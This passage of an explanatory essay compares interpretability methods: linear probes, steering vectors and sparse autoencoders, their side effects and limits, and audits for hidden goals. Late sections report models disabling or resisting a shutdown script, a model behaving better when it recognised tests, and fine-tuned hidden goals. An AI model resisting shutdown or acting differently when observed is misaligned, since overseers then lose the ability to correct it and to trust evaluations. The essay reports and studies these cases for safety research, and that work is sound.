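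AxBench can't settle the matter because it doesn't test for changes in other behaviours. Its relevance score is also lenient. In the version that Arad and colleagues used, the judge considers only whether an answer is on topic, not how informative it is. A steered model could invent facts or become more willing to help with harmful requests without losing points. AxBench does allow a comparison on relevance, and at any given relevance score, ReFT-r1 put more of the concept into answers than the other steering methods, including SAE latents. However, Wu and colleagues also cite Karvonen and co-authors (2024), who found that SAEs offered the best trade-off for stopping a model from using regular expressions (search patterns for text) in its code.

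Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of steering vectors much more broadly in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They built mean-difference vectors for 67 behaviours, including thoroughness, concision and the detection of harmful intent, in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5 7B. About 50 vectors per model reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. The team steered with each of these at five strengths, within the range that left the text intact, and had a separate model score the answers from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

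Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs showed a significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't produce these effects.

Some of the side effects may follow from the concepts themselves. A single pattern, from elaborate to terse answers, accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in the effects. Making an answer more thorough will usually make it less concise, even with a perfectly separated thoroughness feature. Separation could help only with side effects that the target behaviour doesn't require, and the experiment doesn't identify which ones those are.

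Overlap between steering vectors poorly predicted their side effects. Cosine similarity explained at most 19 percent of the variation, and the best of several adjusted versions explained 23 percent. A vector with a low cosine similarity to the refusal direction could still affect refusals. Some pairs of vectors also had opposite effects on each other's target behaviors. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't predict this difference. Ong and colleagues also cite Bhandari and co-authors (2026), who found that making steering vectors orthogonal did not eliminate the interference.

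Predictions of a steering vector's effects were more accurate when they accounted for what the later layers do. The method fits a linear map from activations at the steered layer to those a few layers later, using ordinary unsteered text, and trains a probe for each behaviour at the later layer. Passing a steering vector through the map and then the probes gave the correct sign for 68 to 78 percent of the largest predicted effects, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common sign. This check needs no SAE, but it covers only behaviours listed in advance.

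Steering with SAE latents has side effects too. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered with 300 latents in each of four models, from Pythia 70M to Llama 3.1 8B. Duan measured how consistently each latent changed the model's output scores across texts, and how many latents in a later layer it moved, relative to the size of its effect on the output. Statistics computed before steering could identify latents with cleaner effects, but the results differed between models. Crowding, meaning how many other latents have similar directions, was the leading predictor only in GPT-2 small. In that model, the latents predicted to be clean did better on both measures. In Llama, they moved fewer other latents, but their effects on the output were no more consistent.

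The way a latent is applied can add side effects. Arad and colleagues describe replacing the model's activation with the SAE's altered reconstruction, which loses whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Jørgensen and Hansen add the missing part back, but they still call steering with latents a form of "*controlled* damage" and consider it of limited use in production.

Duan and Ong and colleagues measured different things, so their results don't show which method has fewer off-target effects. Duan counted changes in later latents after a small addition at one token, and some of those changes may be part of the intended effect, since a latent for Paris ought to affect one for France. Ong and colleagues steered whole answers and scored the behaviour in them. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) finds that crowding also helps to predict how easily SAE latents steer refusals, with a rank correlation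 of about 0.44 in absolute value across 89 latents, but it leaves measuring off-target effects to future work.

A direct test would steer a model towards the same behaviour with a mean-difference vector and with an SAE latent, and score both on a fixed list of other behaviours. Both methods would have to change the target behaviour by the same amount, because a method that barely changes the target will usually change little else. Ong and colleagues' list of 67 behaviours would be a reasonable place to start, at least for those that have a suitable latent. Their full grid required about 128,000 generated answers per model, but comparing a few behaviours would need far fewer.

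## What does a successful probe or steering vector leave unproven?

The comparisons of probes, steering vectors and SAEs measured how well each method performs, but researchers also treat good performance as evidence about the model itself. A probe for flattery might classify new texts almost perfectly, and adding its direction might make a model flatter people. Neither result establishes that the direction is the model's own flattery feature, or that the model uses it whenever it flatters.

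### Five claims about a direction

The table lists the claims roughly from weakest to strongest. The last column gives the closest match among the six levels that Shi and colleagues use to grade evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| The property can be read from the activations | A probe works on new texts and clearly beats a control | Representation, accessibility |
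| The direction is the model's own | The method recovers the true direction, apart from its sign and length | Identification |
| Changing the activation along the direction changes behaviour | Steering works | Causal deployment, in part |
| The model normally uses the direction | Removing it changes behaviour through the supposed pathway | Causal deployment |
| The direction explains the computation | The explanation predicts experiments it was not fitted to | Mechanistic faithfulness |

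The remaining level, functional substitution, means the model behaves the same when researchers replace its activations with reconstructions. This test applies to SAEs, since a single direction can't reconstruct an activation.

Shi and colleagues warn that meeting one of their levels does not imply meeting the earlier ones. A contaminated vector can steer a model well without being one of the model's own directions. A later layer may also use a feature without recovering its value accurately, so a poor probe score does not show that the model doesn't use the feature.

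### Did the model compute the property, or did the probe?

A probe is a small trained model, and it may compute the property from other features the language model has. Suppose a language model has separate features for Paris, Lyon and Marseille, but none for French cities in general. A linear probe for "mentions a French city" can add the directions of those three features and classify every text about those cities correctly. A probe with a hidden layer can compute more complicated combinations, such as "mentions exactly one of the three".

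Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed *control tasks* to measure how much of a probe's accuracy could come from what the probe itself learns. Their main example was predicting a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

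On one layer of ELMo, a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer both predicted the real part-of-speech tags about 97 percent of the time. On the random tags, the linear probe scored about 71 percent and the hidden-layer probe about 93 percent. Because the hidden-layer probe can learn almost any labelling of words, its success on the real tags is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

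In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained small neural networks as probes to predict an object's colour from a model's activations on prompts such as "What color is a {X}?", with different objects in the training and test sets. The correct colour was among the probe's ten highest-ranked answers 82 to 88 percent of the time, but control probes trained on shuffled labels reached 88 to 99 percent. There are so few common colours that a probe can score well by listing the ten most frequent ones, regardless of the object.

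The probes in the earlier comparisons were mostly linear and gave one yes-or-no answer per text. Random labels for whole texts wouldn't be a useful control there, because a probe that memorised them couldn't predict the labels of new texts. The random labels need to be assigned to something that recurs across texts, such as a word or an author. Another useful baseline is a classifier that uses only the text. Counting words worked almost as well as probing on AxBench's detection test, so a high probe score there doesn't show that the model computed anything beyond which words were present.

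None of this depends on superposition. The probe for French cities would work the same way if the three cities had perpendicular directions. It matters when researchers use the probe's accuracy to claim that the model has a concept, but not when someone only wants a detector. A cyberattack monitor is just as useful if the probe does part of the computation.

### Removing a direction

Steering shows that the model *can* respond to a change along a direction. To find out whether it normally relies on that direction, researchers can remove it. If v has length one, they replace each activation h with

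h − (v·h)v,

which sets the readout along v to zero and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. If the behaviour disappears, the direction was in some sense necessary for it.

Arditi and co-authors (2024) studied refusal in 13 open chat models. In each model, they computed a direction by subtracting the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean activation on harmful ones. Removing this direction at every layer and token made the models answer most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Together, these results are much better evidence that refusal depends on the direction than steering alone would be.

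One difficulty with removing a direction comes from superposition. In the earlier example, the French direction is (1, 0), the dog direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the trained probe for French is (1, −0.75), or (0.8, −0.6) when scaled to length one. A French text with no dog in it has the activation (1, 0). Removing the probe's direction leaves (0.36, 0.48), which is 0.6 times the dog direction. This removes the French signal but adds a weak dog signal, so either change could explain a difference in the model's behaviour. Removing the French direction itself leaves (0, 0), with no dog signal added.

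Contaminated contrast data causes a similar problem even when all the features are perpendicular. In the earlier example, the mean difference contained one unit of the concept and half a unit of formal tone. Removing that direction from an activation that contains one unit of the concept and no formal tone leaves 0.2 units of the concept and −0.4 units of formal tone. The remaining concept might be enough to sustain the behaviour, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept.

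If removing a direction doesn't change the model's behavior, the model may also have a second copy of the information, or later layers may compute it again. If removing it does change the behavior, the effect needs a suitable comparison. Random directions are a weak comparison, because in 4,096 dimensions a random direction carries on average only 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length. Removing one changes almost nothing, so nearly any direction with real content will look important beside it. A fairer comparison would be directions for unrelated concepts along which activations vary about as much.

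### An intervention that works through an inactive pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found a way for a direction to pass all of these tests even though the model does not use it. A small network is enough to show how this happens. Let s be 1 for a French text and −1 for an English one. Suppose the network's activation is

h = (s, 0, s)

and its output is y = 2h₂ + h₃. The output is then always equal to s, and all of it comes through the third coordinate. The first coordinate also contains s, but nothing later reads it. The second has a strong effect on the output, but it is always zero, so in normal operation it contributes nothing.

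Now take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which has no component along the third coordinate.

- **Reading:** v·h is s/√2, so its sign gives the language correctly every time.
- **Steering:** adding αv raises the output by √2α.
- **Removal:** taking v out of a French activation leaves (½, −½, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. For an English activation it rises from −1 to 0.
- **Swapping:** giving an English activation the French value along v changes it from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1), and the output becomes 1, as it would be for a French text.

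The first coordinate supplies information about the language, and the second passes it to the output. This pathway is active only during the intervention.

The example also suggests a check, which is to remove the first coordinate from v. The later computation ignores that coordinate, so removing it should not change the effect of the swap. But this leaves (0, 1, 0), and every French and English activation is zero along that direction, so there is nothing to swap and the effect vanishes. The direction the network really uses, (0, 0, 1), passes the check because its first coordinate is already zero.

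Makelov and co-authors applied this idea to GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They trained a direction in one layer's neurons so that swapping along it would change which name the model predicted. Most of the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that later weights cancel out, but a direction elsewhere in the model passed the same check. Wu, Geiger and co-authors (2024) replied that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations that most people would accept. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and co-authors had trained and evaluated the directions.

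In the small network, the mean difference between French and English activations is (2, 0, 2), which has no component along the inactive second coordinate because a mean difference picks up only what varies between the groups. A direction optimised to change the output can include that coordinate. ReFT-r1 trains its directions both to detect and to steer, and (1, 1, 0)/√2 would do well at both. It is not known whether any ReFT-r1 directions work this way, and the steering scores are not enough to determine it.

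The small network stores one feature in three dimensions, so the effect doesn't require superposition, though superposition may make such pathways more common. In a crowded layer, a direction that stays inactive throughout a narrow set of test sentences probably belongs to features those sentences don't contain. If so, testing on a wider range of text would show that the direction normally does something else.

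### Many steering vectors with the same effect

Researchers can get different vectors for the same concept because of chance differences between examples, contamination or optimisation. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that researchers cannot tell from the model's behaviour which vector is right. They call two vectors equivalent if adding either one gives the same outputs for every prompt at every steering strength. Vectors that differ only in length count as the same direction.

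Their main argument uses a linear approximation. For a small change, the effect of a steering vector v on the output logits is roughly Jv, where J is the matrix of each logit's sensitivity to each coordinate of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Suppose the output depends only on the first two of three coordinates. Then (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have the same steering effect, although they point about 79 degrees apart. Testing more prompts won't distinguish the two vectors if the third coordinate doesn't affect the output on any of those prompts.

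Real models may not ignore any direction completely. A model with 4,000 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has more than enough outputs for every direction to affect at least one of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that the outputs depend mostly on a few directions, by their count 57 out of 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B. But this count leaves out directions with weak effects as well as those with none, and a weak effect can matter when the steering is strong. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction that makes no difference to a recipe might matter for a legal question. A second argument in the paper changes coordinates and adjusts the later weights to compensate, so it does not produce two equivalent vectors for one fixed model.

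Venkatesh and Kurapath tested steering for three traits (formality, politeness and humour) in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each trait, they computed a mean-difference vector from 50 pairs of prompts, then altered it by adding random vectors at right angles to it. They compared replies steered by the original and altered vectors, using word lists and other simple markers to score each trait from 0 to 1. The two kinds of vector gave nearly the same average scores. The difference averaged 0.08 standard deviations for Qwen and 0.10 for Llama, below the limit of 0.2 they had set for a negligible effect.

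Another result makes this agreement hard to interpret. When Venkatesh and Kurapath steered with the random perpendicular vector *alone*, the scores were 96 to 101 percent of those for the real steering vector. The theory doesn't predict this, because a direction the model ignores should do nothing by itself. The simplest explanation is that neither vector moved the scores much. They describe a gap of 0.022 in Qwen's formality scores as less than 2.5 percent, which implies the scores were around 0.9 or higher on a scale that ends at 1. They had also expected the two vectors' scores to be highly correlated, but the correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.41.

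There is better evidence that very different vectors can have the same effect. Nadaf cites Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024), who found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all made a model write code. Each could be called a "write code" vector, but at most a few of them can be close to any one direction that the model itself uses to write code.

Superposition doesn't cause this kind of ambiguity and may even reduce it. Two vectors are equivalent only if their difference lies along directions that later layers ignore, and a layer packed with features that affect the output has few such directions to spare. What superposition does affect is whether researchers can meet the conditions that would make the vector unique. Venkatesh and Kurapath list four, any one of which would be enough:

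- **Independence:** the traits vary independently, are not normally distributed, and combine linearly in the activation. Independent component analysis, a standard statistical method, can then separate them.
- **Sparsity:** the true vector has few non-zero coordinates, and researchers can observe its effect on enough different outputs.
- **Several environments:** the trait's effect stays the same across settings while misleading correlations change.
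- **Consistency across layers:** a known map relates the vector at one layer to the vector at the next.

Standard independent component analysis assumes no more sources than dimensions, which superposition violates. The sparsity condition concerns how many coordinates a feature's direction uses, whereas SAEs assume only that few features are present on each token. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, in *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts*, start from differences between texts that vary in several concepts at once, so researchers don't need contrast pairs that isolate one concept. The condition that requires several environments is the easiest to apply to an ordinary steering vector, for instance by building contrast sets from different kinds of text and keeping what they have in common. Venkatesh and Kurapath describe an experiment of this kind that varies topic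 and genre, but leave a systematic comparison of the four conditions to future work.

For someone who only wants to control a model, two vectors that have the same effect on every prompt are equally good. The risk is that two vectors have the same effect on the test prompts but different effects on other prompts.

### Steering towards an answer that the logit lens cannot find

If steering and reading used the same direction, we might expect them to succeed and fail together. Nadaf tested a version of this idea with *function vectors*, which make a model perform a task. The vector for antonyms, for example, was the average activation on prompts with worked examples of antonyms minus the average on prompts without examples. Nadaf studied 12 short tasks, such as naming capitals, forming plurals and giving a word's first letter, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma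 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

Nadaf read the answer with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to an activation from an earlier layer and requires no training. The lens counted as successful on a task if, at some layer, the correct first token ranked in the top ten for more than 10 percent of the examples. Steering counted as successful if it produced the right answer more than 10 percent of the time. The table shows the results for all 72 combinations of task and model.

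| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens doesn't find it | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf found more cases in which steering worked but the answer was not readable than cases of the reverse, which Nadaf had expected to find. For capitals on the base Llama model, steering was 88 percent accurate, while the lens found the answer in at most 5.6 percent of examples.

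This is a weaker result than the title suggests. The lens is not a trained probe, and Nadaf used it to look for the answer ("Paris") rather than the task ("name the capital"), which is what a function vector is supposed to represent. A linear probe for the task might well succeed, since the function vector is the average difference between activations with and without examples of the task. Nadaf also applied the lens to activations from unsteered prompts, where its reading at the last layer is the model's normal output. So "not decodable" partly means that the unsteered model rarely ranked the right token in its top ten. It is unsurprising that an added instruction can help a model produce an answer it wasn't about to give.

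Nadaf reaches a similar interpretation from other evidence. Applying the output layer directly to the function vectors gave mostly meaningless tokens, even for vectors that steered with over 90 percent accuracy. Steering also worked best in early layers, while answers became readable only in late ones. Both findings fit the idea that the vector starts a computation that later layers carry out.

Stronger decoders recovered some of the ten cases. A version of the lens that rescales and shifts each coordinate recovered only one borderline case. Probes with a hidden layer recovered five, and Nadaf describes the other five as invisible to every decoder in the study. However, three of those five are inconclusive because they come from the colour task, where the control probes scored so high that no real probe could have beaten them by much. The probes also had fewer than 100 distinct inputs per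 task to learn from, so a failure is only weak evidence that the information was missing.

Nadaf also applied the lens after steering. On the instruction-tuned Mistral model, steering raised the lens's success on colours from about 1 percent to 92 percent. On the base Llama model, the lens's best result for capitals was only 7.8 percent even after steering. Nadaf suggests that steering changes readable content in Mistral but redirects later processing in Llama. But the scoring may account for some of this difference. Steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, while the lens was scored only on whether the next token was the answer's first. If the layers examined include the last one, the 7.8 percent measures the steered model's own next-token predictions. That fits steering's 88 percent accuracy only if the capital usually came later in the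 reply or the lens was scored against the wrong form of the token.

The gap between steering and reading would exist even without superposition. A network with perpendicular features could also store an instruction in an early layer and compute the answer later. The study shows that steering can succeed without leaving an answer the logit lens can read, so anyone using the lens to check for steering could miss it. It doesn't show that a trained linear probe would fail.

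### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and co-authors (2025) used separated features to identify and then change what a classifier relied on, a method they called SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming). They trained a linear classifier on a model's activations to predict whether an online biography described a professor or a nurse. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could do equally well by learning gender.

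They tested it on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Although the classifier had looked excellent as a probe for profession on its training distribution, it predicted profession correctly only 62 percent of the time on this set, using activations from Pythia 70M, a very small language model. Its answers matched the person's gender 87 percent of the time. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy on any of the four groups, was 24 percent.

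SHIFT first estimates how much each SAE latent contributes to the classifier's output. For Pythia, this gave 67 influential latents. A person then looked at the texts that activated each latent and judged whether it was related to the profession. They judged 55 irrelevant, many because they responded to words such as gendered pronouns and names. The team set those 55 latents to zero while the model ran. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same unbalanced data with the latents still at zero.

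| Method | Worst-group accuracy, Pythia 70M | Worst-group accuracy, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24% | 18% |
| Random latents removed | 24% | 18% |
| Neurons removed, chosen using balanced data | 42% | 6% |
| Classifier based on similarity to 20 keywords | 68% | 87% |
| SHIFT | 76% | 50% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 89% | 93% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 92% | 93% |

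Removing random latents made no difference, so the improvement depended on which latents the team chose. Removing neurons worked much less well, even though the team chose them using balanced data, which SHIFT does not need. With retraining, SHIFT came close to matching a classifier trained on balanced data.

This is stronger evidence than a successful probe or steering vector usually provides. The team identified what the classifier relied on, predicted that removing it would help with groups missing from the training data, and found that it did. Their result explains why the classifier failed, but not how the language model infers someone's gender.

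The original failure came from the training data, not from superposition. Gender and profession matched perfectly in that data, so a classifier could have confused them even if the model stored them along perpendicular directions. Separated features do have a theoretical advantage in repairing the classifier. Suppose the gender direction is (1, 0) and the nurse direction is (0.6, 0.8). On a text with the nurse feature but no gender information, a perfect gender latent is zero, so switching it off leaves the activation unchanged. Projecting out the gender direction changes (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8), which removes part of the nurse feature. Retraining the classifier could make up for much of that loss.

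The experiment lacks the comparison needed to show whether the advantage matters in practice. A researcher who suspected that the classifier relied on gender could collect other texts about men and women, with professions balanced, compute a mean-difference direction for gender, remove it from the activations and retrain the classifier. Related tools existed well before SHIFT. Ravfogel and co-authors (2020), for example, removed gender from representations of biographies by repeatedly training a gender classifier and projecting out the direction it had found. The neuron baseline can't stand in for this comparison, because a supervised direction doesn't have to line up with neurons either.

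The keyword classifier comes closest. It describes each biography by how similar its activation is to the activations for 20 words such as "hospital" and "university", so it uses directions for named concepts and ignores superposition. On Gemma it did much better than SHIFT without retraining and slightly worse than SHIFT with retraining. The comparison with retraining is fairer because the keyword method also trains a new classifier. If a supervised gender direction closed the remaining gap, the SAE's main benefit here would be letting someone notice gender without already suspecting it.

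## Does the shortcut keep researchers from finding what they did not look for?

Researchers have to choose a concept before they can train a probe for it. If a model has a harmful tendency that nobody has thought of, even many accurate probes for other concepts may miss it. An SAE may let someone notice a problem they didn't already suspect, such as a classifier's reliance on gender.

This objection matters when the goal is to find out what is wrong with a model, or to show that nothing is wrong. It hardly affects someone who only wants to detect requests for malware or make replies less formal.

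### The argument for listing every feature

Elhage and colleagues thought a complete list of features was the most promising basis for claims about what a model will never do. With a full list, a researcher could test a claim about all features by checking each one. The list would also include any dangerous feature that nobody had predicted.

They did not expect to show that a model has no deception feature, because a model that can follow the plot of a crime novel presumably represents deception. The useful question is whether deception features help produce the model's own behaviour. To answer it, researchers would have to trace what each feature does as well as find it.

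Because of superposition, researchers can't make the list by finding one feature, removing its direction from the activations and repeating the search until nothing is left. That would work if all the features had perpendicular directions. In the earlier triangle of three features, removing the first direction leaves the other two pointing in opposite directions along a single line, each at 87 percent of its original length. Removing that line leaves nothing, although the search has identified at most two of the three features. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, removing 4,096 independent directions empties the activations even if the layer stores millions of features. So researchers can't show that a set of probes is complete by removing all the probes' directions and finding nothing left.

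A less ambitious plan is to understand the model on one kind of text at a time. Elhage and colleagues found that features that occurred together in their toy models tended to have perpendicular directions, so overlap mattered less within a narrow range of inputs. They doubted that this would be enough for safety, because a claim about what a model will never do has to hold on every kind of input, including inputs unlike the training data. The same criticism applies to a probe validated on only one kind of text.

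### Would the list be enough?

The argument requires a complete list of concepts, and no current method can show that its list is complete. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, notes that larger SAEs pick up concepts that smaller ones leave in their reconstruction error. Some of an SAE's reconstruction error therefore consists of concepts it has not listed. Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, is quoted in *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) as having suggested that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

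SAEs are especially likely to miss rare features because they learn only from the activations in their training data. Suppose a feature is present on one token in a billion, perhaps because it responds to a secret phrase. One of the steering studies used 200 million tokens for each SAE, and the chance that the feature appears even once in that many tokens is only 18 percent. It would have to appear many times before the SAE learned a latent for it.

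Researchers would also have to recognise a dangerous feature when they reached it. There are too many latents to label by hand, so they usually show a language model some texts on which a latent is strongly active and others on which it isn't, and ask what the first group has in common. The resulting label can be too broad, as with the earlier "living room" latent that did not respond to French living rooms, but a label that is too narrow would be worse for safety. If a latent responds mostly to formal business letters but also to one rare kind of fraud, its strongest examples might all be business letters, so the label would omit the fraud and researchers would not look at the latent again.

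Even a complete list of features with accurate labels would not show what the features do together. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, gave a deliberately silly example, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026). A neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when a neuron for socks is also active. Ten million features form about 50 trillion pairs, so nobody could inspect every pair, let alone every larger group. Elhage and colleagues plan to deal with this by tracing computations, which is a much bigger job than listing features.

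Probes cannot prove that a dangerous feature is absent, and neither can a failed search through an SAE's latents. Researchers today are therefore choosing between two incomplete methods. A better way to compare them is by how many unexpected things each one finds.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs did worse than simpler methods on tasks where the concept is an input, and did well on tasks where it is an output. The concept is an input when the researcher already has it in mind, as in detecting mentions of basketball players, steering a model towards the Golden Gate Bridge or making it unlearn facts about biological weapons. It is an output when the researcher has to discover it, as in finding which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it.

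A concept is "unknown" here if the researcher doesn't know that it is relevant, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher might know what surprise is but not that it predicts clicks. To find out, they can train an SAE on headlines, see which latents best predict the clicks, and read the labels of those latents. The SAEs that Peng and colleagues describe had latents for protests, economic inequality and cats in headlines. In speeches to the US Congress, they had latents for criticism of congressional inaction and for people named Katie or Kathryn, which few people would have thought to probe for.

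This explains the earlier results well, but the finding is only about headlines. If the surprise latent predicts clicks, readers probably respond to surprise or something that goes with it. We learn little from that about what the language model does with surprise when it writes, and nothing about whether the model has a dangerous feature.

Peng and colleagues' other main example is closer to safety. Lindsey and co-authors (2025) examined what a model represents while it adds numbers or writes a rhyming poem. They used a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's. The DeepMind team counts among the successes of such methods the discovery of *implicit planning*, in which the model prepares for something it has not yet written. Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* describes a similar surprise from a jailbreak,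 in which the model recognised that the user had asked for dangerous information well before it managed to steer the conversation back. Anthropic's researchers say they would not have guessed many of their findings in advance, though they acknowledge that other methods can often address the same problems.

SAEs also led to the discovery that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. Steering with the directions involved changed whether the model said it didn't know. The DeepMind team points out that there are many ways to find a vector that disrupts such answers, so the steering result alone would not be impressive. It was interesting because the researchers had not used refusals to answer in their search, and a connection they had not selected for is stronger evidence of a real discovery.

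To show that SAEs are especially good at discovery, researchers need to compare them with other discovery methods. Peng and colleagues argue that the simple methods that beat SAEs are badly suited to listing unknown concepts. This is clearly true of logistic regression, which needs labels for a concept. It is less clear for prompting, since a researcher can ask a language model to read a thousand headlines and suggest what the popular ones have in common.

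Peng and colleagues also mention classifiers built from concepts that a language model proposes, and they count these concepts as known because something has to specify them before training. But they define an unknown concept as one that the *researcher* can't specify. If a language model suggests "surprise" and a probe for surprise then predicts clicks, the researcher has learned the same thing as with the SAE.

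A language model could propose a million concepts to probe for, and labelled examples for all of them would cost only around $8,000 at the cost per concept that Wu and colleagues reported. In the earlier idealised calculation, a million probes with a threshold of 0.7 would produce only about four false readings per token. These probes could find many things researchers had not thought of, but they would still miss concepts that the language model can't name or wouldn't propose.

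### The hidden-goal experiment

Researchers can test discovery methods by hiding something in a model and seeing whether people can find it. Marks and co-authors (2025) did this in an *auditing game*, separate from their work on the profession classifier. Some researchers fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to work out what it was. The DeepMind team cites extracting a hidden goal as one of the tasks SAEs have proved useful for.

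The game has an advantage over most interpretability research because somebody knows the right answer. A description of the model's inner workings, however impressive, doesn't count unless it leads to the hidden goal. The auditors couldn't begin by training a probe for that goal, because they didn't know which examples to collect.

But planting the goal also made it easier to find. The auditors received a dataset that included a small fraction of documents used to plant the goal, which looked obviously suspicious. The DeepMind team argues that some of the successful solutions therefore amounted to "a fancy semantic search". An SAE could help with such a search by grouping documents about the same odd subject, even if its latents revealed nothing about how the goal affects the model's decisions. There may be no such documents for a goal that arises by accident during ordinary training. The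 team still thinks researchers learned something from the experiment about finding hidden goals, but it is very unsure whether the methods would work on a goal that nobody planted.

Researchers could measure how much the SAE contributes by giving a second group of auditors the same model and documents but no SAE. Withholding the suspicious documents from both groups would test whether either can find the goal from the model itself. These comparisons would also be better evidence about superposition than a single success, because an SAE can help auditors search a text collection whether or not its latents match the model's own features.

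### Finding surprises without separating features

Some methods that now compete with SAEs for this work don't use the model's internals at all. One is *prefilling*, which means writing the start of the model's answer, for instance "My secret plan is", and letting the model continue. The DeepMind team reports being pleasantly surprised by it, and it turned out to be the best available method for getting models to reveal secret knowledge. Researchers can use it without having a direction for the secret or knowing what the secret is.

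The team also describes a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems in a computer terminal. The model had been told that it would be shut down after requesting its next problem, but it could disable the script that did this, and sometimes did. Its written reasoning suggested that it could not both finish its maths and allow the shutdown, and sometimes put the maths first, which is a more ordinary explanation than self-preservation. When the researchers made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

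These methods depend on what a model writes, so they can mislead researchers if the model can't describe the cause of its behaviour or writes reasoning that doesn't match the computation. Researchers have therefore tried to get descriptions from the activations. Anthropic trained language models, called *activation oracles*, to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists this work under December 2025. A researcher can ask an open question, such as "What is the model trying to do here?", without first naming the concept.

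Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) goes further and turns activations into text. Anthropic says it developed the method because, although SAEs had taught its researchers a great deal, their outputs "don't speak for themselves". The new method produces paragraphs that anyone can read, rather than lists of active latents that someone still has to interpret.

A readable explanation of an activation can still be false. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that users can't trace which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the model writing the explanation may invent thoughts that were never there. A false explanation could be harder to catch than a mislabelled latent, because a latent at least has a fixed direction that researchers can test on new texts. These explanations are best treated as hypotheses to check. Researchers could check one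 by building a probe, so they would use the shortcut after the concept has a name.

Ordinary probes can also surprise researchers, as when the probe for AI-written text turned out to respond to punctuation. But such surprises are usually about the probe or its training data, so they don't replace a search of the whole model.

This evidence undermines the claim that researchers must resolve superposition before they can discover anything, though it doesn't show that SAEs are unnecessary. Anyone arguing for separating features has to show that it finds different things, or finds them more reliably, which requires running the methods on the same models.

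### Evaluation awareness

Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is often cited in support of simple methods, but it also illustrates the objection to them. According to the DeepMind team, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. When Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, misaligned behaviour returned at the 8 percent rate mentioned earlier.

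SAEs did not beat the plain steering vector here. The DeepMind team says it would have predicted the opposite a year earlier, because evaluation awareness is abstract and an SAE might have offered a cleaner direction for it. Nanda (2025) used the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, to argue for judging methods by how well they do on concrete safety tasks.

The vector worked because the team knew what to steer against. Researchers had theorised for years that models might behave differently when they recognised a test, so the concept already had a name when the strange result appeared. Without that theory, the team might have taken a score of 0 percent as very good news and never built the vector. The case is strong evidence that the shortcut helps researchers act on a suspicion, but this suspicion came from earlier theory, not from the shortcut.

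### What should interpretability researchers work on?

DeepMind's team had already given SAE research a lower priority, and in *A Pragmatic Vision* it also gave up near-complete reverse engineering as its main goal. Nanda explained his own change of mind on the 80,000 Hours podcast that year, saying he couldn't see a realistic world in which researchers understand enough of a model's messiness to offer "robust guarantees" (quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*).

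The team's main evidence was its own year of work on SAEs. It had measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with a given number of active latents. The scores improved, but nobody knew how useful a smaller error was. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but seemed highly unrealistic. The team learned more from practical tests, including the harmful-request experiment in which SAE probes generalised worse than expected.

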